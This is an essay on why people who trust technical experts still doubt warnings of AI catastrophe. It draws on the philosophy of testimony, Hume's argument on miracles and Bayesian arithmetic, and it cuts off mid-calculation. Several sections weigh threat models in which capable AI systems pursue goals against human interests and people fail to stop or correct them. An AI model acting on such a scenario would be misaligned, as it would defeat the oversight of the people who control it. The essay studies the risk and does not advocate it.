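# Why People Who Trust a Technical Expert Still Doubt Warnings of AI Catastrophe

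## The puzzle and the ideas needed to state it

Some of the people who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) warn that it may kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humanity. Many people who would trust these experts on almost any other question about computers doubt them on this one. Philosophers have long argued over when one person's word gives another a reason to believe something, and probability theory has a rule for how much a report should change a listener's belief. Both bear on whether the doubters are mistaken, as do experiments on how people respond to warnings.

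Olle Häggström, a mathematician who works on AI risk, has described meeting this doubt among friends. When a friend asks what he has been up to, his honest answer is bleak, because he sees no good solution coming and doesn't claim that his own efforts have achieved much. The friend becomes kinder as the conversation gets darker, and this often annoys Häggström. He senses that the friend is attending to his state of mind and not to the danger, which the friend does not think is real. He had been similarly annoyed when organisers invited him to a panel on the "opportunities and fears" of AI. He agreed to come if they changed "fears" to "risks", and they did.

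Häggström has tried several responses. Changing the subject keeps things pleasant but wastes a chance to talk about something he considers tremendously important. Explaining what governments might do leads to questions such as "What about China?" He thinks these questions are fair and extremely difficult, and a friend who is only playing devil's advocate can use them to win the argument. Telling the friend that they are talking past each other has soured at least one conversation. He does not much blame his friends, because he can imagine being in a similar position. If a deeply religious person feared that a sibling would burn in hell for a same-sex relationship, and asked him for advice assuming that hell is real, he doubts that he could answer without condescension.

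This is only Häggström's account, and his friends have not given theirs. He infers their disbelief partly from subtle cues, and he does not say how far they trust him on technical questions. We cannot tell from his story how common this pattern is, and polls find a good deal of public concern about AI. But the story illustrates the puzzle, in which a listener trusts the speaker on technical matters and understands the speaker's claim about AI, yet does not come to believe it. This is not contradictory, and it seems odd only if we assume that trusting people means believing whatever they tell you.

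### The claim and the number attached to it

The extreme AI risk claim is that advanced AI has a substantial probability of killing or permanently disempowering humanity. A person's p(doom) is the probability they give for such an outcome. The figure means little unless we know which outcome and time span the person had in mind. Human extinction by 2100 is a much narrower event than a permanent loss of control at any date, so a person can, without contradiction, give a low probability for extinction and a higher one for loss of control. Experts' figures range from near zero to near certainty.

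The extreme AI risk claim is about a probability, so "believing it" is ambiguous. Suppose a speaker puts the chance of catastrophe this century at 30 per cent. The listener thinks there is one chance in five that the speaker is right, and four chances in five that there is no danger at all. She thinks the speaker is probably wrong, yet her own p(doom) is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 per cent, far more than most people would tolerate from an aeroplane. Even a much smaller figure may matter. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, a guide from a campaign group that calls for a pause in AI development, says that a 1 per cent chance of eight billion deaths deserves the same weight as the certain death of 80 million people. Weighing small probabilities so literally is open to dispute, but a listener can reject what the speaker says and still have grounds for alarm.

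### Four ways for a warning to fall short

A speaker who comes away disappointed may have met any of four responses, and across a dinner table they look much alike.

- Not understanding: the listener pictures something else, perhaps a robot with a grudge, or a fault that anyone could cure with an off switch. PauseAI blames jargon for some of this, and also the habit of expecting a very intelligent machine to be wise and kind as well.
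- Not believing: the listener could restate the claim accurately and thinks it is false.
- Believing at a lower probability: the listener moves towards the speaker and stops short, going from 1 per cent to 5, say, when the speaker's figure is 30.
- Believing without acting: the listener accepts the claim and carries on as before, out of a sense of powerlessness or for want of anything useful to do.

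PauseAI likewise treats the danger as hard to understand, hard to believe and hard to act on, and deals with each difficulty separately. Its account leaves out the listener who is partly persuaded, though she may be quite common and may have responded exactly as she should. The group also takes the danger as established, and so explains disbelief mainly by denial and the comfort of other explanations. That may fairly explain why people who are wrong disbelieve, but a comforting motive does not show that the doubters are wrong, given the evidence they have.

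Mixing up these responses does practical harm in conversation. Häggström sometimes tells his friends that everyone faces the danger together, so they have as much reason as he does to work on it. This is a good reply to someone who believes the warning and does nothing, but it assumes the point in dispute if the friend doesn't believe it. Häggström's defence is that by then the conversation has usually moved on to what would follow if the danger were real. But a friend can suppose that the danger is real for the sake of argument without believing it, so a question about China asked on that basis doesn't show that the friend accepts the warning.

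### Why anyone's word is a reason to believe

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* uses "testimony" broadly, for any case in which one person tells something to someone else, in or out of court. Here it means telling someone that something is so, when the listener takes this as a reason to believe it.

The philosopher C. A. J. Coady proposed a narrower definition in 1992, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out. A statement counts as testimony only if it is evidence for what it states and the speaker offers it as evidence. The speaker must also have the competence, authority or credentials to state it truly, and the statement must bear on an unresolved question and go to people who need evidence about it. By that standard it would be unclear whether anyone can testify that AI threatens humanity, since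 people disagree about whether anyone is competent to say so. Critics object that someone you know to be hopeless on a subject can still testify about it, even though you gain no evidence from the testimony. The broad definition fits that case better, because it leaves listeners to weigh the speaker's competence when they decide whether to believe.

Most philosophers agree that testimony is an important source of knowledge. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, describes their debate as largely about how and when people learn from others. The two main answers are reductionism and anti-reductionism, terms Coady introduced in 1973.

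Reductionists hold that a listener needs evidence that the speaker is reliable. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of Miracles* (1748) that we trust testimony only because we have found that people's reports usually match the facts. If experience had not also shown that people tend to tell the truth and feel ashamed when caught lying, he thought, we would have no reason to trust them at all. In the modern version, a listener may believe a report only if she has positive reasons to think it reliable, and those reasons cannot ultimately rest on testimony.

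Some reductionists require reasons to trust testimony in general. Their critics answer that nobody has checked more than a small fraction of what other people say, and that checking Alice's word against Bill's, and Bill's against Carly's, either goes round in a circle or never stops. Local reductionists therefore require only reasons to trust a particular speaker on a particular occasion. Such reasons are easy to get when a friend repairs your computer, because you can switch it on and see whether it works. It is harder for local reductionism to explain why small children seem to learn from their parents without any such evidence, and why travellers seem entitled to believe a stranger who gives them directions to their hotel.

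Anti-reductionists start from cases like these and hold that a listener may believe what she hears unless she has reason to doubt it. Thomas Reid argued in his *Inquiry* of 1764 (in *The Philosophy of Reid*) that if trust came from experience, it would grow with experience, but it is strongest in childhood and experience then restrains it. He concluded that people have a natural disposition to believe what others tell them, which he called the principle of credulity. Coady (1992) defended a similar view in *Testimony*. He pointed out that "Jones told me" can be as proper an answer as "I saw it" when someone asks why you believe something.

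The standing objection is that this licenses gullibility. In one philosopher's example, aliens drop a notebook, apparently in English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of their friends. You have no particular reason to doubt the report, but believing it still seems rash. Coady's own argument for trusting testimony is also weaker for forecasts about AI. Coady argued that people could not understand one another unless they mostly agreed, and mostly told the truth, about what they can plainly observe. *Review of Coady, C.A. J. Testimony* notes that the argument leaves room for massive error on theoretical matters, which include what a machine more capable than any yet built would do.

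### What the claim itself contributes

On both accounts, a listener loses the right to believe testimony when she has an undefeated reason to think it false or unlikely to be true. Philosophers call such a reason a defeater. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* includes both doubts the listener has and doubts she ought to have, given her evidence. A defeater may concern the speaker, who might be a known liar or have been drinking, or it may concern the claim itself.

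Hume wrote that the more unusual a fact is, the weaker the evidence that testimony provides for it. He cited a Roman proverb about a man famous for his integrity: "I should not believe such a story were it told me by Cato." Someone could say this without doubting Cato's honesty. Reid trusted testimony far more than Hume did, but he too said that judgment inclines to belief "when there is nothing put into the opposite scale", and that people learn to suspect some of what they hear as their reason matures. Diller (2010), in *Refining Reid's Principle of Credulity*, restates Reid's principle as a rule, "Accept others' assertions", which other considerations can override. People learn those considerations from their own lives, so two people may follow the same rule, hear the same sentence, and disagree about whether to believe it.

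Fricker (1994), a modern reductionist, gives the example in *Against Gullibility* of a previously reliable informant who announces that she has seen flying saucers. Her hearer wonders whether she has gone crazy, has been tricked, is joking, or really saw them. Her past reliability counts in her favour but does not settle the matter, because the hearer has to explain why she said it, and that it is true is only one possible explanation. Fricker would let us presume that a stranger is competent to tell us what he had for breakfast or where he works, but on subjects where people are often wrong, she wants us to have specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances.

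So a listener who doubts the extreme AI risk claim because of its content has not broken any of these philosophers' rules. She may still have misjudged how unlikely the claim is, or given that unlikelihood too much weight against the speaker's word, but we need numbers to tell whether she has.

### How far a report should move a listener

Fricker separates the evidence a listener already had about a claim from the evidence that the speaker's assertion adds. When they pull hard in opposite directions she calls it a "Humean collision", and she remarks in a note that an adequate treatment would bring in probabilities. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, keeps the two kinds of evidence apart in just this way. Write H for the claim and R for the event that the speaker reports it. In its usual form the rule is

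P(H given R) = P(R given H) × P(H) / P(R).

The same formula holds for not-H, the claim's being false. Dividing one by the other cancels P(R) and leaves the form in odds, where the odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds come from the listener's prior, the probability she gave the claim before the speaker spoke. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the speaker would make this report if the claim were true, divided by the false-report rate, which is the probability that he would make it if the claim were false. The posterior odds are the odds she should give the claim after hearing him.

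Suppose your laptop has become slow, and a friend who is good with computers tells you that the drive is failing. To use invented numbers, say you previously thought a failing drive caused one such slowdown in five, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. Your friend would blame the drive nine times in ten if it were failing, and one time in twenty if something else were wrong. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, and the posterior odds are 18 to 4, or 4.5 to 1. You should now be about 82 per cent sure that the drive is failing. Your friend, who has run a test on it, may be 99 per cent sure. This difference doesn't mean that you distrust him.

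Honesty alone does not produce a high likelihood ratio. If your friend sincerely blamed the drive for every slow laptop he saw, he would make the report whether it was true or false. The ratio would then be 1, and your odds should stay at 1 to 4. Häggström's friends may be reasoning in roughly this way when they focus on his state of mind. If they think worry would lead him to give the same warning even if there were no danger, his warning should move them little, however honest and able they think he is. Or they may regard him as an excellent witness and respond with the same kindness, but have started from such long odds against catastrophe that they still doubt it after hearing his warning.

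## How improbable a claim a trusted person's word can support

The less likely a trusted speaker would be to make a claim if it were false, the more improbable the claim can be before a listener should doubt him. Hume worked on this problem in his essay on miracles, fifteen years before Thomas Bayes's work on probability was published, and philosophers still dispute whether Hume compared the right probabilities.

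### Hume's argument

Hume's target was religious miracles, but most of his reasoning applies to any surprising report. It has five steps.

1. Experience is our only guide to matters of fact, and a wise person proportions belief to it. If a hundred trials went one way and fifty went the other, we should expect the commoner result with some doubt. If only one trial went the other way, we can be fairly confident.
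2. Testimony is evidence of the same kind. Its strength varies with the number and character of the witnesses and with what they stand to gain. Their manner matters too, since both hesitation and too much vehemence are grounds for suspicion.
3. When a witness reports something we have seldom observed, our experience of witnesses favours the report and our experience of the world counts against it. Each weakens the other, and we are entitled only to the confidence left over.
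4. A miracle violates a law of nature. Uniform experience supports the law, so the case against a miracle is as strong as any argument from experience can be.
5. Testimony can therefore establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the miracle.

This leaves open that some testimony might be good enough. In the second half of the essay, Hume argues that none ever has been, partly because people love to hear and repeat tales of wonders. He compares miracle stories to village gossip about marriages. Neighbours pair off almost any two young people of equal rank who meet, because such news is pleasant to tell. Sensible people wait for better evidence before believing it.

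Hume also imagines two cases. In the first, every historian of England agrees that Queen Elizabeth died on 1 January 1600, was buried for a month, and then returned to reign for three more years. Hume would conclude that she had faked her death. In the second, writers in every language agree that the whole earth was dark for eight days from that same date. He would accept this, because the decay and dissolution of nature is "rendered probable by so many analogies" that extensive and uniform testimony could establish a sign of it. So Hume did not rule out testimony of catastrophe, although the witnesses in his example were numerous and described a past event. He did extend his argument to prophecies, but only because foretelling the future exceeds human power, and an engineer who forecasts what a machine will do from how it works does not claim such a power.

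### The prince who had never seen ice

Hume's example of a sensible doubter is an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume says the prince "reasoned justly", though the reports were true. Water does not harden gradually as it cools, so even a careful observer in a hot country would have had no hint of ice. Hume adds in a footnote that ice was extraordinary to such people but not miraculous. People in Sumatra, for example, had never seen water in Russia in winter, so they could not be sure what it would do there.

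Earman, a philosopher of science and one of Hume's harshest critics, argues in *Hume's Abject Failure* that this defence is inadequate. He points out that if our species arose in the heat of Africa, all of humanity was once in the prince's position, and the uniform experience of everyone alive would then have amounted to a full proof against ice. He thinks the mistake is treating uniform experience as certainty. A person who gives ice a probability of zero can never learn of it from travellers, however many arrive, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Earman thinks the prince had some reason to give it a higher probability, since he must have seen vapour condense and molten metal harden as they cooled.

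Rockwood raises a related objection in *Two (Failed) Versions of Hume's Argument Against Miracles*. We can reason from observed cases to an unobserved one only if they are relevantly similar. Rockwood uses this point to defend belief in miracles, since an act of God would not be an ordinary case, but it applies at least as well to the prince, whose thousands of warm days were poor evidence about a Russian January. The prince was right to doubt the first traveller, but he would have been wrong to go on doubting as if his experience covered every climate. The same caution applies to reasoning from existing machines to one that nobody has built, though it is not evidence about whether that machine would be dangerous.

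### A worked example

Suppose a listener gives a claim a prior probability of 1 in 1,000. The speaker would make the claim 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 1 per cent if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 999 by 90 gives posterior odds of 90 to 999, so the listener should now give the claim a probability of about 8 per cent.

Out of 100,000 claims like this one, 100 are true, and the speaker asserts 90 of them. The other 99,900 are false, and he asserts 1 per cent of those, which is 999. He therefore makes 1,089 assertions, of which only 90 are true. He is a good witness, and his word makes the claim about eighty times more probable, but the listener should still think he is probably wrong.

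A claim with a prior of 1 in 1,000 needs a likelihood ratio of 999 to reach even odds. If the speaker still made the claim 90 per cent of the time when it was true, his false-report rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.09 per cent. At the 1 per cent rate his ratio is 90, so his word can make a claim more likely than not only if its prior is above 1 in 91. A claim is extraordinary if its prior is so low that an ordinarily reliable report does not make it probable, so a claim that is extraordinary from one witness may be believable from a more reliable one.

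The Roman who would not have believed a story even from Cato could have been reasoning in this way. Parsons says in *Hume on Miracles* that no sane person would have believed Mother Teresa if she had announced that she flew to her Nobel Peace Prize ceremony by flapping her arms. Earman accepts the proverb about Cato if it means that, for any witness who might lie or make a mistake, some story is so improbable that the witness's word should not make it more likely than not. But he denies that some stories are so improbable that no possible witness could make them more likely than not, because a low enough false-report rate can overcome any prior above zero.

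Several witnesses can support a more improbable claim than one can. If a second speaker, equally reliable and independent of the first, makes the same claim, the odds rise to 8,100 to 999, a probability of 89 per cent. A third would bring it to 99.9 per cent. On these numbers, the prince should have believed in ice after hearing from two travellers, provided that neither had heard the story from the other.

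### Price's lottery

The minister Richard Price arranged for Bayes's essay to be published after Bayes's death. According to *Richard Price, the First Bayesian* (Stigler, 2018), Price wrote roughly half of the essay and was motivated by a wish to refute Hume on miracles. He did not disclose this motive in 1763 but made it public in 1767.

His objection was that we believe reports of very improbable things every day. The clearest example is a lottery. Suppose a newspaper gets the winning number right 99 per cent of the time, and it reports that ticket 718,204 has won out of a million. Everyone believes such reports, and they are right to. But the prior probability of that ticket winning was one in a million, and the chance of an error in the paper is one in a hundred. If we simply compared the two, as Hume's fifth step seems to require, we would reject the report because an error is far more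 likely.

Hume's comparison goes wrong because it uses the chance of any error. To print 718,204 falsely, the newspaper must make an error and also pick that number out of 999,999 wrong ones. The false-report rate for this report is therefore 0.01 / 999,999, or about one in 100 million. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by that figure, or almost 99 million. Multiplying by prior odds of 1 to 999,999 gives posterior odds of 99 to 1. The number of tickets cancels out, so the report is 99% likely to be true, which is the same as the newspaper's general accuracy.

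This does not happen with every improbable report. Earman compares the lottery with another of Price's examples, in which someone draws a ball from an urn. Suppose the urn holds one white ball and 999 black ones, and the witness mistakes the colour one time in ten. The table compares his report of a white ball with a lottery report from an equally fallible witness and with the speaker's report in the worked example. In all three cases, the prior is 1 in 1,000 and the speaker would make the report 90 per cent of the time if it were true.

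| Report | False-report rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket 79 won, out of 1,000 | about 0.01% | 8,991 | 90% |
| The claim in the worked example | 1% | 90 | 8% |
| The ball was white | 10% | 9 | 0.9% |

A witness's report that a ball is white is hard to believe because every time he misjudges a black ball, he gives that same report. A witness who misreads a lottery ticket, by contrast, might name any of 999 wrong numbers.

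Price knew that his argument had limits. He noticed that people readily believe a report that ticket 1,500 was drawn first but hesitate over ticket 1, which was just as likely. He also imagined a group betting on which number will come up first. If a man who knows about the bet reports that the number they bet on was drawn, they will doubt him, but they will believe a stranger who has never heard of the bet, because he had "nothing but the reality of the fact" to make him name that number. Price conceded that marvellous stories tempt people to deceive. Earman (1993), in *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles*, observes that this concession is enough for a probabilistic version of Hume's argument, because religious feeling and the love of wonder give people reasons to report miracles that never happened.

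### Earman's attack and Millican's defence

Earman's most damaging charge is that Hume's maxim, the fifth step, is empty. He argues that once we have heard the testimony, its falsehood is "more miraculous" than the event only if the event is now more likely than not. The maxim then reduces to the tautology that testimony makes a miracle credible only when it makes the miracle credible.

The philosopher Peter Millican argues in *Earman on Hume on Miracles* that this misreads the text. He says Hume was weighing how often testimony of a given kind is false against how rare the event is, leaving the testimony aside, and that we can judge the two separately. Millican imagines a man called Fred, who tests positive for a genetic condition that affects one person in a million. The test is right 99.9 per cent of the time. Hume would have asked which is rarer, the condition or a mistaken test. If a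 billion people took the test, there would be 999 true positives and almost a million false ones, so Fred's chance of having the condition is only 1 in 1,002. Most people would think he almost certainly has it, because they ignore how rare the condition is when they judge the evidence. Psychologists call this mistake the base-rate fallacy, and Millican credits Hume with noticing it more than two centuries before they did.

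Millican argues that Hume's wording of the maxim works for Fred because the test has only two possible results, but fails for lotteries and much ordinary news. In 1967 an outsider called Foinavon, at odds of 100 to 1, won the Grand National horse race after a pile-up at the 23rd fence stopped all the leading horses. Even if the BBC got one such announcement in twenty wrong, listeners were right to believe this one, because a mistaken announcer would have been very unlikely to give that particular story. Millican rewrites the maxim to say that a report can make an improbable event more likely than not only if the chance of getting that very report, had the event not happened, is lower than the prior probability of the event. The newspaper's lottery report meets this condition, since the chance of that false report is one in 100 million and the prior is one in a million. The speaker in the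 worked example does not meet it, since the corresponding figures are 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000.

Millican also rejects an assumption he finds in both Hume and Price, that a given kind of testimony is equally reliable whatever it reports. In *Weighing Up Hume's "Of Miracles"*, Millican (2024) describes a newspaper that reports a daily prize draw correctly 97 per cent of the time. When it reports the most common result, it is right 99.99 per cent of the time. When it reports a result a million times rarer, it is right less than once in 10,000. So knowing that a person is nearly always right is not enough to settle how far we should believe them on a particular occasion.

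The two philosophers also disagree about whether Hume ruled miracles out completely. Earman takes Hume to have given them a probability of zero, which would make all further inquiry pointless. Millican cites a 1761 letter in which Hume wrote that proofs vary in strength and that a stronger one overcomes a weaker. Earman, who quotes the same letter in his book, answers that if Hume meant it, a miracle differs from any other surprising event only in degree, and Hume no longer has a special argument against miracles.

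Earman and Millican disagree about Hume, but they give a listener much the same advice. Neither would let her set the event's prior probability at zero, and both think that whether she should believe a particular report depends on how easily it could arise if it were false. Earman proves that enough independent witnesses can make any event with a prior above zero almost certain, provided each is somewhat more likely to report the event if it happened than if it did not. Millican replies that we must also know that the witnesses are independent, and in practice Earman agrees. Earman would not believe in alien abductions on the word of hundreds of millions of people, because he thinks that films and television have shaped what they say. On either account, Hume can't dismiss miracle reports in general without examining them. Millican admits that his revised maxim is no "magic bullet", since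 to use it we must find out how people come to make false reports of the kind in question.

### Extraordinary claims and extraordinary evidence

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the slogan that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but the idea is much older. Earman quotes Peter Annet, an eighteenth-century critic of the resurrection story, who wrote that an extraordinary history "should have more than common proof". Earman considers the idea a platitude, because the defenders of miracles also accepted it and believed they had such proof.

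The slogan is true if "extraordinary evidence" means evidence with a high likelihood ratio. A claim with a prior of 1 in 1,000 needs a ratio of about 1,000 to reach even odds. But evidence with a high ratio can look ordinary. The lottery report had a ratio of almost 99 million, and it was one line in a newspaper. So the slogan does not justify demanding a special kind of evidence, such as a laboratory demonstration, when testimony with a low enough false-report rate would do.

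In *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* (2016), the geologist David Deming complained that Sagan never defined "extraordinary" and that people have used the word to dismiss ideas that were merely new or unorthodox. Following Hume, he called a claim extraordinary only if a massive body of evidence directly contradicts it, and he took extraordinary evidence to be a very large number of observations. Deming is right that novelty alone does not make a claim improbable. But his standard leaves out other reasons for a low prior. A claim that no observation contradicts may still depend on several unlikely steps. The number of observations is also a poor measure of evidence by itself, because a thousand reports that people would have made whether or not the claim was true have a likelihood ratio of 1.

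### Predictions of doom

People have often predicted the end of the world and been wrong, many of them sincerely. In October 1844, thousands of Americans who followed the preacher William Miller waited for Christ to return. Someone who wrongly predicts doom is more like the witness at the urn than the newspaper with its lottery number. People have reached this conclusion through scripture, fear, faulty arithmetic and a wish for attention. Because these different errors lead to much the same report, the false-report rate is higher, even for honest speakers.

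A speaker's false-report rate, meaning how often he would give a warning if there were no danger, can greatly affect how much his warning should persuade a listener. If the prior probability of the danger is 1 in 100, a figure chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple, and he would give the warning 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real, then a false-report rate of 1 per cent means his warning raises the probability to 48 per cent. A rate of 10 per cent means it rises to 8 per cent, and a rate of 45 per cent means it rises to only 2 per cent. So a listener may believe a friend about a failing drive and doubt him about the end of humanity without thinking him less honest about the second.

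She should estimate the false-report rate carefully, though. Even if every past prediction of doom was wrong, the rate could be low, because most people never predict a catastrophe. The rate also depends on whom she compares him with, a point Earman makes about miracles. Religious enthusiasts in general may often be deceived, but believers who think faith needs no miracles, and who are determined to keep false ones out of the record, may seldom be. Similarly, an engineer who usually plays down alarms, and who resisted this one for years, has a lower false-report rate than someone announcing a fourth catastrophe after three that never came.

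A speaker also cannot make a forecast more credible by adding detail. The details in the BBC's report of the Grand National, such as Foinavon and the 23rd fence, made it more credible because they came from what had happened in the race. A forecaster describing how a future machine would seize control has no such event to draw on, so each detail he adds makes the whole story less likely to come true. The detail may still help a listener who can check the reasoning, because she then has less to take on his word.

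## Whether catastrophe from AI is an extraordinary claim

Whether a claim is extraordinary depends on its prior probability, and history can yield very different priors for an AI catastrophe. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, compared superhuman AI with several kinds of past events to estimate the chance that it causes human extinction by 2070. The estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which comparisons were used and how they were combined. If a witness with the likelihood ratio of 90 from the earlier worked example reported that extinction was coming, the report would raise a prior of 1 in 10,000 to just under 1 per cent, and a prior of 1 in 6 to about 95 per cent.

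### The case that it is extraordinary

Freitas-Groff cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, who used the age of our species to put the risk of human extinction from natural causes at about 1 in 400,000 a year. People had no AI in that time, so the figure is little guide to the risk from a new machine. But humanity's long survival through plagues, famines and ice ages does mean that people are hard to wipe out.

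Predictions that technology would end civilisation have also failed. Ben Landau-Taylor makes a strong case from this record in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). In 1932 the former prime minister Stanley Baldwin told the British parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly from the air. Bombers did destroy cities in that war, but it killed about 7 per cent of Europeans, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which was fought with pikes and muskets. People went on to fear worldwide fallout, mass famine, exhausted resources, nuclear winter and an uninhabitably hot planet. Landau-Taylor finds that each time, thinkers describe something that really could destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and then they or their popularisers conclude, on much weaker grounds, that it will happen soon. The public loses interest after twenty or thirty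 years.

If he is right, the false-report rate for such warnings is high. He doesn't think this refutes the warning about AI, and he wants people to judge each prediction on its technical merits. The history he describes also includes dangers that shrank because people acted. Wealthy countries made industry filter its waste in the 1970s, and manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. When people heed a warning and remove the danger, the warning can look like a false alarm afterwards.

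### The case that it is ordinary

Building something more capable than yourself without knowing how to control it sounds dangerous to most people, even before they have heard any theory. *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence*, a forum post, tries to derive catastrophe from five similarly intuitive premises: AI keeps improving, intelligence always helps, nobody knows how to give AI human values, resources are finite, and nobody could stop an AI more intelligent than people.

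A commenter who shares the worry disagrees that the claim is ordinary just because it follows from plain facts, since everyone thinks that about their own conclusions. The commenter also finds the premises less plain than they look, because AI could keep improving and still level off below human ability, and most people would expect to be able to switch a machine off. Another commenter adds that a company can't sell an AI that ignores its users, so commercial pressure already produces some control. The first commenter prefers a campaign group's simpler argument that companies are spending billions on systems they don't know how to control, while their executives admit that humanity might die out.

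That argument makes it hard to call the worry strange, but common sense supports only the conclusion that such systems are dangerous, which is also true of chemical plants. To accept a substantial probability that everyone dies or permanently loses control, a listener needs either further argument or a comparison with something that has done similar damage.

### What to compare AI with

The two sides choose different reference classes, meaning the sets of past cases they use to judge how likely a new case is. One way to compare classes is to ask what each would have led people to conclude about earlier technologies. The percentages below are Freitas-Groff's weighted averages for the fifty years after superhuman AI arrives.

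| Reference class | Chance of extinction | Result for earlier technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and germ warfare | 0.005% | A tiny risk for every invention, from the bicycle to the nuclear bomb |
| Earlier inventions that looked threatening | 3.9% | A very high risk for the first few, then less and less |
| Arrival of a more intelligent species | 6.7% | No answer, since no earlier invention was intelligent |
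| Serious defects in products | 2.3% | Frequent faults, but no guide to whether a fault could kill everyone |

Nothing has yet contradicted the very small figure in the first row, but no one in 1945 could have used it to see that the nuclear bomb deserved more attention than the bicycle.

Freitas-Groff starts with an even chance that a threatening invention will cause extinction, and lowers the estimate each time humanity survives one. After n survivals, the estimate for the next invention is 1 / (2 + 2n). Humanity has survived nine kinds of threatening invention, which gives 1 in 20. But the same rule would have given the first such invention a 50 per cent chance of ending humanity and the fifth a 10 per cent chance, so Freitas-Groff suggests treating the results as upper bounds. Surviving nine threats is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each had carried a 20 per cent risk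 of extinction, humanity would still have had about a 13 per cent chance of surviving all nine, and people can only look back on such a record if they survived.

The comparison with intelligent species depends heavily on which animals count. About half of all species of very large animals died out soon after humans arrived. Freitas-Groff knows of no other ape that has caused an extinction, so the figure falls to about 6 per cent when averaged over the eight species of great ape, and to 0.1 per cent when averaged over some 450 species of primate. He also quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's observation that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Supporters of the comparison can reply that AI, unlike earlier inventions, resembles an intelligent species. That may be true, but then the history of technology cannot be used to test the comparison.

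A listener might instead group AI with all the other new things people have feared. *The doomers were right*, by algon33, reports that Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, has compared fears of AI to old fears of coffee. Scott Alexander objects on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that people also worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol. He says we can learn from past panics only if we know they are more common than neglected dangers, and he doubts anyone has established this.

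Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* examined 88 health and environmental cases that critics had described as needless regulation. It found only four, including saccharin and the American swine flu scare of 1976, in which regulators had acted against a danger that later evidence showed did not exist. About a third of the 88 were real dangers, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. But the paper counted an alarm as false only if regulators had acted on it, which excluded the supposed link between the measles vaccine and autism. It also began with alleged false alarms rather than all warnings, so its count doesn't show how often warnings come true, though it does give us reason to check before calling an old warning false.

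The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think none of these comparisons is adequate. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they point out that insurers have records of similar drivers, and that scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts. They argue that extinct animals and industrial accidents provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development because of such estimates, and that people who want restrictions must justify their figures.

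This is a good objection to a confident estimate of 20 per cent, but it applies equally to a confident estimate of 0.001 per cent. If no reference class is useful, the doubter cannot use one to show that the claim is extraordinary. The burden of proof that Narayanan and Kapoor describe concerns what governments may impose on people, and it does not fall on only one side when a listener is deciding what to believe. Freitas-Groff defends reference classes more modestly, as a way to see which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or a low figure.

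### Steps that must all hold, and routes that might each suffice

The argument for catastrophe has at least five steps: developers build systems more capable than people, the systems pursue goals, those goals conflict with human interests, people fail to stop or correct the systems, and the damage is permanent. Doubters tend to read the argument as requiring every step to hold. If each step has a 50 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is about 3 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it is about 33 per cent. So the number of steps alone does not settle much, and moderate disagreements about each step can produce a tenfold disagreement about the chance of all five.

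People can easily forget that the probability of each step should be estimated as if the earlier steps have already happened. Someone estimating whether people could stop a dangerous system should picture one that is already more capable than people. If she pictures a present-day chatbot, she will probably underestimate how likely the later steps are.

Believers often read the argument disjunctively, so any one of several routes to catastrophe would be enough. On this view, a listener who finds a robot uprising far-fetched has dealt with only one route. Ten independent routes with a 5 per cent chance each would give a 40 per cent chance of at least one disaster. But the routes are not independent, because they all need very capable systems and a single safeguard might block several. If all ten also depended on one condition with a 50 per cent chance of being met, the total would fall to 20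 per cent. A sensible estimate has to combine the two readings by accounting for both the steps that every route shares and those that differ.

Progress in AI has made the early steps much less doubtful. By December 2026, AI systems could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They also worked as agents, carrying out long tasks towards a goal, alone or in large teams. A listener who once doubted that machines could do demanding intellectual work should have changed her mind. She also cannot assume that developers will be able to control these systems in time, because methods for controlling and monitoring them remain imperfect. But a mathematical proof is not evidence that a system would try to take power, that people would fail to stop it, or that they would never recover, and these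 later steps still depend mostly on argument.

### When the speaker gives a probability

Most people who warn of an AI catastrophe give it a probability, such as 20 per cent, rather than saying it will happen. A listener who puts the probability at 1 per cent may still think it quite possible that a better-informed person would put it at 20 per cent.

A claim that catastrophe has a 20 per cent chance is hard to check, because that figure may have been right even if nothing happens. A good record on other forecasts helps less than one might expect, because a forecaster could greatly exaggerate rare dangers and still have an excellent record. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the better forecaster would get the better score,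 we would need about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

The listener therefore has to decide how much weight to give the speaker's figure. Suppose she starts at 1 per cent, the expert says 20 per cent, and she gives the expert's opinion a weight of 30 per cent and her own 70. She could average the two probabilities:

0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.067, or 6.7 per cent.

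Or she could average the logarithms of the odds, which are 1 to 99 for her and 1 to 4 for the expert:

0.7 × ln(1/99) + 0.3 × ln(1/4) = −3.63.
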